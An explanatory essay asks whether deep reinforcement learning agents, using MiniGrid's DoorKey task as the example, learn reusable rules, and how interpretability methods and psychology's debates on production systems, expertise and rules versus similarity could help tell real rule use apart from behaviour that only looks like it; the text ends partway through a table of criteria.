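# Whether deep reinforcement learning agents learn reusable rules, and how such rules could be identified

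## Reinforcement learning and the question about rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent chooses an action, observes what has changed, and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training makes behaviour that brings in more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Researchers have built such agents for chess, video games and simulated machines.

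People often teach a skill as rules, each pairing a type of situation with an action. A trained agent's behaviour can be described the same way. An agent that always picks up a key before it walks to a locked door seems to follow the rule "get the key first". No programmer wrote that rule, and nobody will find it by reading through the weights. The network may still contain something that works like the rule and would carry over to a room the agent has never seen, or it may earn its reward by some much narrower method. Telling these cases apart is harder than it sounds and requires some vocabulary.

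### A small task and the terms that describe it

DoorKey is a task in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for research. A wall divides a square grid into two rooms. The agent and a key are in one room, a green goal square is in the other, and the door between the rooms is locked. The agent has to fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal.

The state is the complete arrangement of this world at one moment, including whether the door is locked. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. Problems in which the two differ are usually called partially observable (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*), and DoorKey is one of them. According to the task's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent receives a block of 7 × 7 cells, with three integers for each cell that give the kind of object, its colour and its state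 (a door can be open, closed or locked). The block shows the world from the agent's own point of view and leaves out anything behind walls or closed doors (*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, 2022). The goal therefore stays out of sight until the door opens.

Five actions have an effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The observation also includes the sentence "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". This sentence is the same at every step of every episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish), so it cannot help a network choose different actions in different situations, even though it reads like a rule given in advance.

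A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this function.

DoorKey's reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the goal, and 0 for failure. The agent gets nothing for taking the key or unlocking the door, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

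$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, sets it to 0.99 in a key-and-door grid much like this one. A reward forty steps ahead is then multiplied by 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If the step limit were 400, an agent that needed 40 steps would receive a reward of 0.91, discounted to about 0.61 at the start.

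Three further quantities matter for training. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent does in that state on average.

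### How training changes the network

Garrido-Merchán trained agents on DoorKey with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that can serve as the example. The network starts with random weights and acts more or less at random. It plays a batch of episodes. Alongside the policy, a component called the critic learns to estimate the value of each state. For every step in the batch the method estimates an advantage, and it then shifts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and actions with a negative one become rarer. The direction of the shift comes from the policy gradient theorem:

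$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected return, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. PPO also limits how far one round of updates may move these probabilities. Then the agent plays a new batch with the changed weights, and the cycle repeats.

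DoorKey gives no reward for picking up the key, yet the agent becomes more likely to do so during training. At first it picks up the key only by chance. Eventually, in a random run, it fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the goal, and the critic's estimates rise for the states just before the goal. Over further batches they rise for earlier states too. Suppose the critic's estimate is now 0.20 for standing in front of the key and 0.35 for holding it (the figures are invented). Picking up the key earns no reward, but its action value is 0 + 0.99 × 0.35, or about 0.35, so its advantage is about 0.15. The update therefore raises the probability of picking up the key.

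Nobody specifies a condition such as "if you lack the key" during this procedure. Each update is based on one action in one situation, but it changes weights that also affect how the agent responds in every other situation. Whether the agent also picks up a key in a different cell or beside a different wall depends on which features of the observation the network happened to use.

Details of the training method can influence which features those are. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares the update above with a version that uses Q in place of the advantage A. The two give the same gradient in expectation, but real training uses finite batches, and most of each batch comes from the agent's habitual route. Suau proves that the advantage scales down situation-action pairs that the current policy produces often, so rare ones weigh relatively more. In experiments on three simple environments,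 agents trained with Q failed once they left their usual path, while agents trained with the advantage held up. Batch size also made a difference. The size of the effect in larger environments is unknown, but the experiments show that two training runs with the same objective can end in different mechanisms.

### Four ways to reach the goal

Published descriptions of DoorKey differ on where the goal is placed. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the door, wall, agent and goal as placed at random. Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* builds a very similar room, with a key and a locked door, and puts the goal in the bottom-right corner. Suppose the goal stays in that corner throughout training. MiniGrid normally generates a new layout for each episode, but suppose also that the agent meets only a limited number of 8 × 8 layouts,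 which differ in where the key and door are. At least four mechanisms would then earn the reward.

One is a stored action sequence for each layout: forward, forward, turn left, pick up, and so on. The first view identifies the layout, and after that the agent could act with its eyes shut. (A network with no memory of earlier steps cannot keep its place in a sequence, so it would have to use each view as the cue for the next action.)

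Another is a table that assigns an action to each cell of the grid. This works only for cells that the agent never has to pass through for two different purposes. In Suau's example, Key2Door, the agent moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the beginning and a door at the end. In training it always starts in cell 2. It has to go left for the key and then back to the right, so up to cell 2 it needs to know whether it has the key. From cell 3 onwards it always has the key, so its location is enough. If a tester puts this agent in cell 6 without the key, a policy that relies on location will try to open the door.

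The agent could also fetch the key, open the door and then head for the corner where the goal has always been. The first two steps match the solution the designers intended, but in the last step the green square does not affect the agent's actions.

Finally, the agent could follow rules based on the objects themselves. It would go to the key if it does not have it, to the door once it has the key, and to the goal once the door is open. These conditions involve only objects and their relation to the agent, not particular cells or corners.

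A network can also combine two or more of the four. It might rely on the objects in the first room and on habit in the second, or apply the object rule to most views and use a few stored responses for awkward ones.

### Why a high score does not decide between them

On the training layouts all four mechanisms reach the goal, and if their routes are equally short they earn the same reward to the last digit. The score measures the result, and here the result is common to all of them. They come apart only when something changes after training:

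| Change after training | Stored sequence | Table of cells | Key, door, then corner | Rule about objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | reaches goal | reaches goal | reaches goal | reaches goal |
| Agent starts in a new cell | fails | depends on whether training covered the cell | reaches goal | reaches goal |
| Key lies in a new place | fails | fails | reaches goal | reaches goal |
| Grid is larger | fails | fails | reaches goal | reaches goal |
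| Goal is away from the corner | fails | fails | fails | reaches goal |

An agent listed as "fails" may occasionally succeed by luck, and an agent that goes by objects could still fail for other reasons, such as not recognising a key against an unfamiliar background. Even so, the table shows that a new test is useful only to the extent that it rules out alternative explanations, since four of the five rows cannot distinguish the corner habit from the object rule.

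Garrido-Merchán's experiments include one of these changes, a different grid size. Each of fifteen training runs on the 8 × 8 grid produced an agent, a network with 12,038 weights. Garrido-Merchán then fitted decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) to imitate the agents. Trees that could use only absolute positions, such as whether the agent's column was 5 or higher, reached average returns of 0.61 and 0.51 on the training size and exactly zero on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Trees that could use relations, such as whether the agent faced the key, scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on all three sizes.

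The trees are imitations, so their success or failure is weak evidence about what the network itself does. But the networks were given the same test and scored 0.95 on the small grid and 0.98 on the large one. Those scores are evidence against stored sequences and against a table of 8 × 8 positions, though the table was never very likely, since a view centred on the agent contains no coordinates. The scores are not evidence against the corner habit, because an agent that heads for the corner transfers perfectly if the goal is in the same corner at every size.

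### Nanda's question, and ways to look inside

Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms that trained networks carry out. His series *200 COP in MI*, which began in December 2022, lists "concrete open problems" in the field, and one instalment covers reinforcement learning. His first question there is how far agents learn to model their environment and how far they are just "a big bundle of learned heuristics". He also asks whether they reason explicitly about their future actions and whether they represent goals internally. Nanda warns that his expertise is in language models and that his views on reinforcement learning are fairly uninformed. He expected these networks to be harder to interpret than ordinary ones, partly because whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do afterwards. For example, picking up the key in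 DoorKey is useful only if the agent goes on to use it.

His contrast only partly matches the question about rules. An agent could follow a rule about the objects in the grid, such as "without the key, go to the key", without modelling what will happen next. A heuristic is also a small rule, and a bundle of heuristics might include one for a key two cells ahead, another for a key to the left, and a third for a key beside the door, but none for keys in general. Whether the agent looks ahead is therefore a separate question from how wide a range of situations a single condition inside the network covers.

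Researchers who try to answer these questions by examining the network's internals often use three terms. An activation is a number that one unit of the network produces while it processes a particular input. Activations change with every observation, while weights stay fixed once training ends. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of the situation from the activations, such as whether the agent holds the key. In an intervention, researchers change certain activations, leave everything else alone, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

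Nanda suggests conceptually dividing a network into parts that process the raw input, work out what to do, and turn the result into actions. The condition of a rule about objects would belong in the middle part. He also advises starting with two nearly identical inputs that lead to importantly different actions, then copying activations from one case into the other, a technique called activation patching. In DoorKey, the two inputs could be the same view with and without the key in hand.

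A successful probe does not show that an agent applies a rule. An agent with the corner habit has to register whether the door is open, and it may also register the green square simply because it is visible. To apply a rule rather than just behave in line with it, the network must represent the condition, and that representation must produce the action. An intervention can test the second requirement. With the door open and the goal in its usual corner, a researcher could replace the activations that encode the goal's position with those from a run in which the goal is elsewhere. An agent that goes by the object should turn towards the new position, while one that goes by habit should continue to the corner.

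## Rule sets in human skill

A person might explain DoorKey as "first the key, then the door, then the goal." Asking whether a network has rules like a person's first requires an account of human skill, and psychologists disagree about that. Some model skill as a large collection of if-then rules. Others think that rules are mainly for beginners and that experts act without them.

### Production systems

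Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, proposed production systems in 1973 as a theory of how people learn and think. Schunn and Klahr explain in *Stances* that such a system has two parts, a declarative memory and a set of if-then rules called productions. Declarative memory contains the current goals and statements about the world and the present situation ("exit signs are red", "someone just shouted 'Fire!'"). A production's condition lists items that must be in memory, and its action either does something in the world or adds a new item to memory. Adding items to memory lets the system work through a task in steps, because one production can add a subgoal such as "find the exit" that appears in the conditions of other productions.

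The system compares all its productions with memory at once, and often several match. For example, someone reading in a library who hears a shout has productions for continuing to read and productions for looking round, and both match. Choosing between them is called conflict resolution. Early systems chose the production whose condition referred to the newest items in memory, chose the one with the most conditions, or followed a fixed ranking. Schunn and Klahr point out that the right order often changes from one task to the next, and that neither newness nor the number of conditions predicts the change well. Later systems learn the order, favouring productions that have often led to success. A few systems fire every matching production, but another component then has to pick one of the suggested actions.

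### A rule set for the key and the door

A production system for DoorKey would keep in memory what the agent sees, whether it has the key, whether the door is open and what the current subgoal is. Eight productions are then enough:

1. IF the door is locked and the agent has no key, THEN make the key the subgoal.
2. IF the door is locked and the agent has the key, THEN make the door the subgoal.
3. IF the door is open and the agent has not reached the doorway, THEN make the doorway the subgoal.
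4. IF the agent is in the doorway or beyond it, THEN make the green square the subgoal.
5. IF the subgoal is in view, THEN take the next step towards it.
6. IF the subgoal is out of view, THEN look around for it.
7. IF the subgoal is the key and the key is straight ahead, THEN pick up.
8. IF the subgoal is the door and the door is straight ahead, THEN toggle.

("Take the next step" and "look around" each stand for a few smaller productions about turning and moving forward. A production does not fire if it would only write what memory already contains.)

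Suppose the agent starts with the key two cells in front of it. Production 1 makes the key the subgoal, and production 5 moves the agent forward. The key is now in the next cell, and productions 5 and 7 both match. In this case, preferring the production with more conditions correctly selects production 7, and the agent picks up the key.

That preference does not settle every conflict. Just after the agent has opened the door, production 8 still matches, because the door is still the subgoal in memory and is still straight ahead. Toggling again would shut it. Production 3 also matches, but both productions have two conditions, so counting conditions gives a tie. The designer has to add a ranking that puts productions that set subgoals first. The method for settling conflicts is therefore part of the rule set, because the agent's behaviour depends on it as well as on the eight productions.

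Schunn and Klahr say that production systems are only partly modular, and warn that a new production can interfere with existing ones. If some layouts had a ball in front of the door, a ninth production for picking up the ball could be added without changing the other eight. But if the agent can carry only one object, it has to put down the key first, and then production 1 matches again and makes it go back for the key. Schunn and Klahr see the same interference in people, whose tennis can suffer when they learn racquetball.

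### From example to rule

Either someone writes these productions or the system learns them. Soar, a production system that Newell developed, learns by compressing successful problem solving into new productions. If it finds by trial and error that a certain key opens a certain door, it creates a production that recognises the relevant features of both and immediately selects the right key.

ACT-R (for "adaptive control of thought–rational") is a production system that the psychologist John Anderson intends as a theory of human thinking. When several productions match, ACT-R chooses the one with the highest utility, a number that it learns from reward. *Simple utility learning*, a page about a Python version of ACT-R, describes methods for learning utilities, all of which are meant to reflect how often a production leads to a reward and how long the reward takes to arrive. This is close to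 the discounted return of the key-and-door agent, and one of the methods, Q-learning, estimates the action values Q(s, a) directly. However, reward in ACT-R adjusts the utilities of productions that already exist as separate items, whereas in a deep reinforcement learning agent it adjusts weights, and it is an open question whether anything like separate productions forms among them.

In ACT-R, learners form new productions mainly from examples. A learner facing an unfamiliar addition problem recalls a solved one and copies its steps, adapting them as necessary. With practice, the learner forms a general production and no longer needs the example. The psychologist Gordon Logan (1988) proposed nearly the opposite order, in which learners begin with a general procedure, store the answers they have worked out, and eventually just recall them.

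Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, looked for signs of both in the same people. Participants first memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. Only afterwards did they learn that each fact was an example of a rule. For skydiving, the second session is always two days later and one hour earlier. Then they practised on new times. A screen showed one of the two sessions, say Friday at 3, and they had to give the other, Sunday at 2. They practised half of the rules from the first session to the second and the other half backwards. There are four ways to find the answer, and they differ in where they work:

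| Method | Works on a new problem | Works equally well in the unpractised direction |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with the memorised example | yes | yes |
| Rule held as a statement ("two days later, one hour earlier") | yes | yes |
| Production | yes | no |
| Recall of an earlier answer | no | yes |

Productions work in one direction because their conditions differ from their actions, so a production that starts from the second session cannot start from the first. If people become slower in the unpractised direction than in the practised one, even on new problems, this is evidence that they have formed productions. Becoming faster on repeated problems is evidence that they recall answers.

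Both effects appeared. In a four-day experiment with 28 students, participants had to start using two more rules in reverse each day. On the last day, they showed no lag for rules they had used in both directions since the first or second day. For rules they began to reverse on the third or fourth day, they were 0.39 seconds slower in the new direction and made 2.8 percentage points more errors. Another 22 students practised for five days with twice as many trials a day, and their lag for the most recently reversed rules reached 0.60 seconds, on answers that took about 6.6 seconds on average. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry between directions emerges after around 50 uses of a rule. The same 22 students took 6.33 seconds on problems they had seen repeatedly and 6.80 seconds on others. By the end, they could not recall 37% of the examples they had started from, yet their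 error rate in the task was only 3%, and those who had forgotten the most were no less accurate than the rest.

The last experiment had 45 participants in three groups. One group practised each rule repeatedly on just two problems, much as the key-and-door agent might train on a handful of layouts. Another group saw only new problems, and a third saw a mixture. When all three groups then solved new problems, the group that had practised on two took 11.2 seconds per answer, against 9.6 and 9.0 for the others. Its error rate was also higher, at 10.1% against 4.0% and 4.5%, though individual differences were so large that this gap was not statistically reliable. People in the mixed group sometimes answered a new problem with the answer to the frequently repeated one.

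The effects are small and the task is artificial. The asymmetry is evidence that practice improved the route from a particular kind of question to its answer, but any learner that strengthens such a route would show it, including a neural network that contains nothing one could write down as a production. The experiments do make it hard to defend the view that a single mechanism produces people's answers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that at any moment a person's answers may come from a mixture of all four methods, in proportions that shift over time.

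Anderson and colleagues also asked 15 participants to report after each answer whether they had used the example or the rule. From the first day, well before any asymmetry appeared, participants reported using the rule for most answers. Anderson and colleagues infer that by "rule" the participants meant a rule they held as a statement. Some reports were implausible, with one participant claiming to use examples every time and another claiming never to use them. Such reports are not surprising in ACT-R, where productions are implicit knowledge that people need not be able to report. Schunn and Klahr give the more familiar case of grammar, which native speakers apply without being able to explain.

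### Experts without rules

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an operations researcher and a philosopher at Berkeley, proposed a different model, in which people acquire a skill in five stages. They wrote *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) for the US Air Force, and the model became influential in fields such as nursing. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restates it with a sixth stage, mastery, for people who go on to change how others practise the skill.

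A novice driver follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as a formula for the safe distance at a given speed. An advanced beginner adds maxims about things that one has to learn to notice, such as keeping back when the driver ahead tilts their head as if looking at a phone. Competent drivers choose a goal, such as arriving quickly, and use it to decide what to ignore. On a motorway exit they weigh the speed, the road surface and the other cars, conclude that they are going too fast, and then decide how to slow down. Proficient drivers feel that they are going too fast without weighing these factors, but still have to decide what to do about it. Experts feel it and ease off the accelerator without having to decide.

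In any rule set, recognising when a rule applies can require a skill that the rule does not contain. Rousse and Dreyfus note that no rule can convey what burning olive oil smells like, so a maxim about burning oil is useful only to a cook who has learnt the smell. Similarly, "the key is straight ahead" is a simple condition in a production rule, but a network has to learn from strings of integers what counts as a key and as straight ahead.

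Rousse and Dreyfus limit their claim about experts to ordinary situations, in which experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" but do what has usually worked. If a situation is new enough, experts fall back on rules and deliberate choice, as a driver from continental Europe does in England. They may also deliberate about a familiar situation if the stakes are high and there is time.

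In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy review the evidence on expert intuition, which they accept is real, and offer a rival theory. In one study, a chess grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Ratings from ordinary games account for 81% of the variance in results at speed chess, where players have about five seconds a move. Fire commanders and intensive-care nurses also often act at once without comparing options.

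They object to the rest of the model because there is little evidence for distinct stages, and the same person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. Physics experts also think about problems more abstractly than novices do, whereas the model predicts that thinking becomes more concrete. The brothers supported their view of expert play with an informal test in which a chess master held his own against a slightly weaker player while adding up numbers read aloud to him. In controlled experiments, this kind of distraction made players choose substantially worse moves, which suggests that good play also needs conscious calculation.

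Some of this criticism does not apply to the qualified version of the claim. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called Fernand Gobet's account of the claim a caricature. Gobet (2018) replied that the Dreyfus brothers had said both that experts calculate when things are not normal and that they do not, without explaining when each applies. The later restatement is clearer on this point but harder to test, because any expert who stops to think can be said to be in an unusual situation.

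Rules could also explain experts' speed and fluency, so these do not settle whether experts have rules. Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, held that intuition is a production firing. Through years of practice a chess player learns thousands of patterns, each with a move attached, and recognising the pattern brings the move to mind. The Dreyfus brothers objected that a chess position contains many such patterns, which would suggest many moves, and that Simon had no mechanism for choosing one. This is the problem of conflict resolution again. They held that the expert sees the position as a whole, which no list of patterns captures.

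Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus first conjectured that the brain produces intuition by storing many past situations and finding one like the present one, according to a piece published by INFORMS (2010). They later gave this up in favour of learned discrimination between patterns, which is roughly what a neural network does. In 1992 Hubert considered reinforcement learning as a model of intuition and found serious problems with it, though Gobet and Chassy note that Stuart was more optimistic in 2004.

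### Two meanings of "comparable to human rules"

Whether a trained agent has rules comparable to a person's therefore depends on whether the person is a novice or an expert. To be comparable to a novice, the agent should have something like the eight productions, with separate conditions and a fixed way of settling conflicts. An agent comparable to an expert should respond well across the normal range of situations, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to a list of rules.

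The same network can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose an agent opens doors reliably in every layout, but nobody can find a separate condition for "the door is locked" inside it. The agent fails the novice's standard, but this doesn't show that it is less skilled than a person, since a human expert might fail in the same way. Reliable performance is also weak evidence for rules, because on the Dreyfus view experts perform reliably without them.

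Agents also acquire skill differently from people. Human learners usually begin with instruction or a worked example and then practise. The key-and-door agent learns only from its own attempts, because its one sentence of text never changes and so gives it no usable instruction. It may come to perform like an expert without ever having followed a stated rule. This difference matters in new situations. Participants in the skydiving task were only a fraction of a second slower in the direction they had not practised, presumably because they still knew the rule as a statement and could work out the answer from it. A network that maps each view straight to an action has no stated rule to work from, so it may fail where a person would only slow down.

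### What could carry over to an agent

Five properties of human rule sets make sense for an agent without any assumption that it thinks in words:

| Property | In a person | In an agent in a key-and-door world |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers a type of case | The skydiving rule works for days and times the person has never seen with it | The agent fetches the key wherever it lies |
| It has a definite condition | "If the light is red" | Having no key, and nothing else about the layout, makes the agent seek the key |
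| It is reusable | Carrying a ten works in every long addition | The agent fetches a key in another task, where the key opens a box |
| It combines with other rules | The result of one step in a calculation sets up the next | Fetching the key still works when a new step comes before or after it |
| It allows for exceptions | A chess player who normally wins material declines a piece offered as a trap | The agent moves a ball that blocks the door and otherwise goes straight to the door |

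All five are matters of degree, for people as well as agents. Production-system theorists expect a skill to transfer to a new task only to the extent that the same productions apply there. Programming students who practise reading LISP code become much better at reading it than at writing it, even though both skills draw on the same facts about the language. A novice's rules also handle exceptions poorly. For example, a novice chess player who always exchanges pieces when the points favour it will sooner or later lose to an opponent who gives up a piece on purpose. It would be odd to require an agent to reuse rules more broadly, or handle exceptions better, than people often do.

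People can sometimes state the rules they follow, but deep reinforcement learning agents mostly cannot. A policy network for DoorKey outputs actions such as turns, steps and toggles and cannot explain them. If someone else writes down a rule for the network, that rule is their hypothesis about it. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Anderson's participants reported their own methods poorly and few people can explain their grammar. It does remove an easy source of evidence, since a researcher can ask a person what the rule is and check the answer against what the person does.

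## Applying a rule and merely behaving as if one did

Even when a person sincerely reports following a rule, a researcher may be unable to confirm it by watching them, because different rules can produce identical behaviour. Confirming a rule is harder still when the agent reports nothing.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagines two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each grammar guides only the boys who learnt it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, though neither guides them.

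A rule fits behaviour if it describes it correctly, and guides behaviour if it causes it. Likewise, an agent conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, whatever the cause. It applies the rule if its behaviour matches because the agent represents the rule's condition and that representation produces the action.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, give the example of two drivers who stop at a red light. One stops because she knows the traffic regulations. The other has never heard of them and stops because the colour is pretty. Both conform to "if the light is red, stop", but only the first applies it. Planets likewise conform to the laws of motion without representing them. In DoorKey, the agent with the corner habit conforms to "go to the green square" as long as the square stays in the corner.

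Quine sets a stricter standard for guidance, requiring the person to know the rule and be able to state it. A DoorKey agent could never meet that standard, and most native speakers do not meet it for English. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers nevertheless follow rules unconsciously, so that one of two equivalent grammars is the right one. Quine asks what evidence could show which. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers for the real parts does not help, because the grammarian does not yet know what the question means. Quine does not rule the idea out, but he demands that any difference between the two grammars show up in what speakers are disposed to do besides accepting the same sentences. They might, for example, readily make some transformations of a sentence and not others.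 King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky met this demand, and argues against it.

"Applying" falls between Quine's two poles, because the agent need not be able to state the rule. The definition is therefore useful only with a test that can distinguish two agents whose actions are the same. Under Hahn and Chater's general test, an agent follows a rule if the best available theory of how it produces its behaviour includes a representation of that rule. They allow any evidence to count towards the best theory, including how fast the agent learns, which cases it finds hard and how well it copes with errors in the data.

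### Matching a new case to what is stored

*Understanding "Rules"* often contrasts applying a rule with comparing a new case to remembered ones. A child forming the past tense of an unfamiliar verb could apply the rule "add -ed", or could inflect it like the most similar verb she knows. Both methods often give the same answer, because similar verbs tend to have similar past tenses.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, locate the difference in how the learner matches a new case to stored information. Take a large, brown, furry animal that barks. The rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match, in which the condition either holds or does not. A comparison with animals met earlier allows a partial match, since a remembered animal can be more or less like the new one. The rule is also more abstract than the case, because it leaves out size and colour. The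 remembered animal comes with as much detail as the new one. The two differences give four combinations:

| | Strict match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Stored item is more abstract than the new case | Rule: "no key, so go to the key" | Prototype: a list of features typical of rooms where the agent should fetch a key, of which enough must be present |
| Stored item is as detailed as the new case | Memory bank: one stored action for each complete view | Similarity: the action from the most similar stored view |

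A rule's condition only has to be more abstract than the case it applies to, so even a long, detailed condition can belong to a rule. People can also compare cases using very abstract descriptions. Evidence that a learner uses abstract descriptions is therefore not enough to show that it uses rules. The same stored fact can serve as a rule or as a basis for comparison. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when someone concludes that a monkey they meet likes bananas, and as a basis for comparison when someone guesses that gorillas like them too.

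Mechanisms from different cells of the table can agree on every case. In one experiment that Hahn and Chater discuss, participants were told to call a drawn animal a "builder" if it had at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body and spots). Checking the list applies a rule, because an animal either has at least two of the features or does not. Comparing the animal with a typical builder relies on similarity. A network with one layer of weights and a threshold gives the same answers, and Hahn and Chater classify it as neither.

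Hahn and Chater extend this conclusion to ordinary networks trained by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, which deep reinforcement learning also uses. Such a network does not store its past inputs, so it cannot compare a new input with them. Nor does it match the input against its weights; activation simply flows through the network. *Understanding "Rules"* also rejects the idea that the units in the middle of the network are rules, because those units hold intermediate results, whereas a rule concerns the step from one result to the next. Weights do govern those steps, but Hahn and Chater see no gain in treating them as statements of a rule when a purely causal account is enough. They add that a classical rule system can accept a new rule by being told it and can generalise across very dissimilar cases, while a network learns gradually and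 generalises best to similar ones.

If Hahn and Chater are right, no DoorKey network applies a rule, whatever researchers find inside it. The definition of "applying" given above is weaker than theirs on one point. It requires the network to represent the condition, for example that the agent has no key, but it allows the weights to link the condition to the action. A production system stores that link as a separate item that one could add or delete, and a network that applies a rule in the weaker sense may have no such item. The weaker definition doesn't require that a network can learn a rule by being told it, but it lets experiments determine whether the network applies one. Hahn and Chater doubt that one answer holds for every network, since people have built networks that implement production systems.

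They also warn that the level of description matters. Production systems can carry out any computation, so a programmer could use productions to implement the nearest-verb method for the past tense, and someone who looked only at the code would wrongly call the method rule-based. Likewise, a network unit that passes on a signal only when its input exceeds a threshold can be described in if-then terms. A list of thousands of such descriptions would be accurate but would not mention keys. For DoorKey, the relevant conditions concern keys, doors, goals and their relation to the agent.

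### One process or two

The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos argues that rules are a special case of similarity. He proposes that people classify an object by comparing its relevant properties with those of a category. They are using a rule when one or a few properties decide the classification, and overall similarity when most properties count about equally, with a continuum between the two. This would explain why rules feel more certain, because checking one property leaves less room for doubt than checking twenty.

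Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects that the proposal treats evidence for a process as its definition. She imagines two people who must decide whether strings of letters are grammatical, given the grammatical example MSSX. The first counts how many changes would turn a new string into the example, and accepts it if there are few. The second checks the string against a written grammar. Both accept MSSSX, and both have looked at every letter, so the number of properties does not distinguish them. If the next string is MSSSSSSX, the second person still accepts it but the first probably does not. Counting shared properties across the whole set now makes the second person a rule user. Yet that person did the same thing both times, and whether a process counts as rule use should not depend on which test items are included.

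The same objection applies to agents. If "having the rule" simply meant fetching the key in unusual layouts, examining the network could tell a researcher nothing more about whether the agent had the rule. Hahn distinguishes the process from the behaviour that is evidence for it, and the definition of "applying" makes the same distinction.

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* treats both rule-based and similarity-based generalization as results of Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs its hypotheses by how well they explain the examples. In his experiment, eight participants saw one or four numbers that a hidden computer program accepted, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers under 100. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After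 seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly all powers of two close to 1 and nearly all other numbers close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples.

In the model, a hypothesis *h* is a set of numbers, such as the even numbers. If the program picks its examples at random from the set, the probability of seeing *n* particular examples is

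$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{n}}$$

if the set contains them all, and zero otherwise. Here |h| is the size of the set. Under 100 there are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and about 50 even numbers. After the single example 16, the data favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After four examples the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The learner then averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their probability. If one hypothesis dominates, the average looks like a rule. If many overlapping hypotheses remain, such as "16 to 23" and "15 to 24", the average looks like similarity.

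The full model accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 74% for a version that only counted shared features and 47% for one that always chose the narrowest hypothesis. The experiment is limited evidence because it had eight participants and used an artificial game, though Tenenbaum reports similar results for learning new words from photographs. His model describes what learners conclude but not how they reach that conclusion. He suggests that people may use separate rule and similarity procedures that together approximate the Bayesian answer. Still, the model shows that a single procedure can produce all-or-nothing behaviour in one task and graded behaviour in another, so neither pattern identifies the mechanism an agent uses.

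### Eight criteria for rule use

In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) propose eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules, and argue that people use several such rules in everyday problems. These include modus ponens (inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p") and the law of large numbers (large samples are more reliable than small ones). The criteria concern people who can read, talk and take instruction, so not all of them suit a policy network.

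| Criterion | Testable on an agent? | Test in a key-and-door world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People do as well on unfamiliar material as on familiar material | Yes | Compare success on views that occurred in training with success on views that did not |
| 2. They do as well on abstract material as on concrete material | In a weakened form | Replace the key with an unfamiliar object that also opens the door, after some experience of what the object does |
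| 3. Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions | Yes | Leave some doors unlocked from the start, save copies of the network during training, and look for a phase in which the agent fetches the key for these doors too |
| 4. They do worse as a problem requires more rules | Yes | Compare layouts that take equally many steps but contain different numbers of locked doors |
| 5. Using a rule makes the next use of it easier | Only if the network has a memory of earlier steps | Put a room that needs the same rule, or a different one, before the test room |
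| 6. They may mention the rule when they think aloud | No | The agent outputs only actions |
| 7. Training on the abstract rule improves performance on specific problems | Only if the agent takes instructions | Vary the text instructions during training, then state a new rule |
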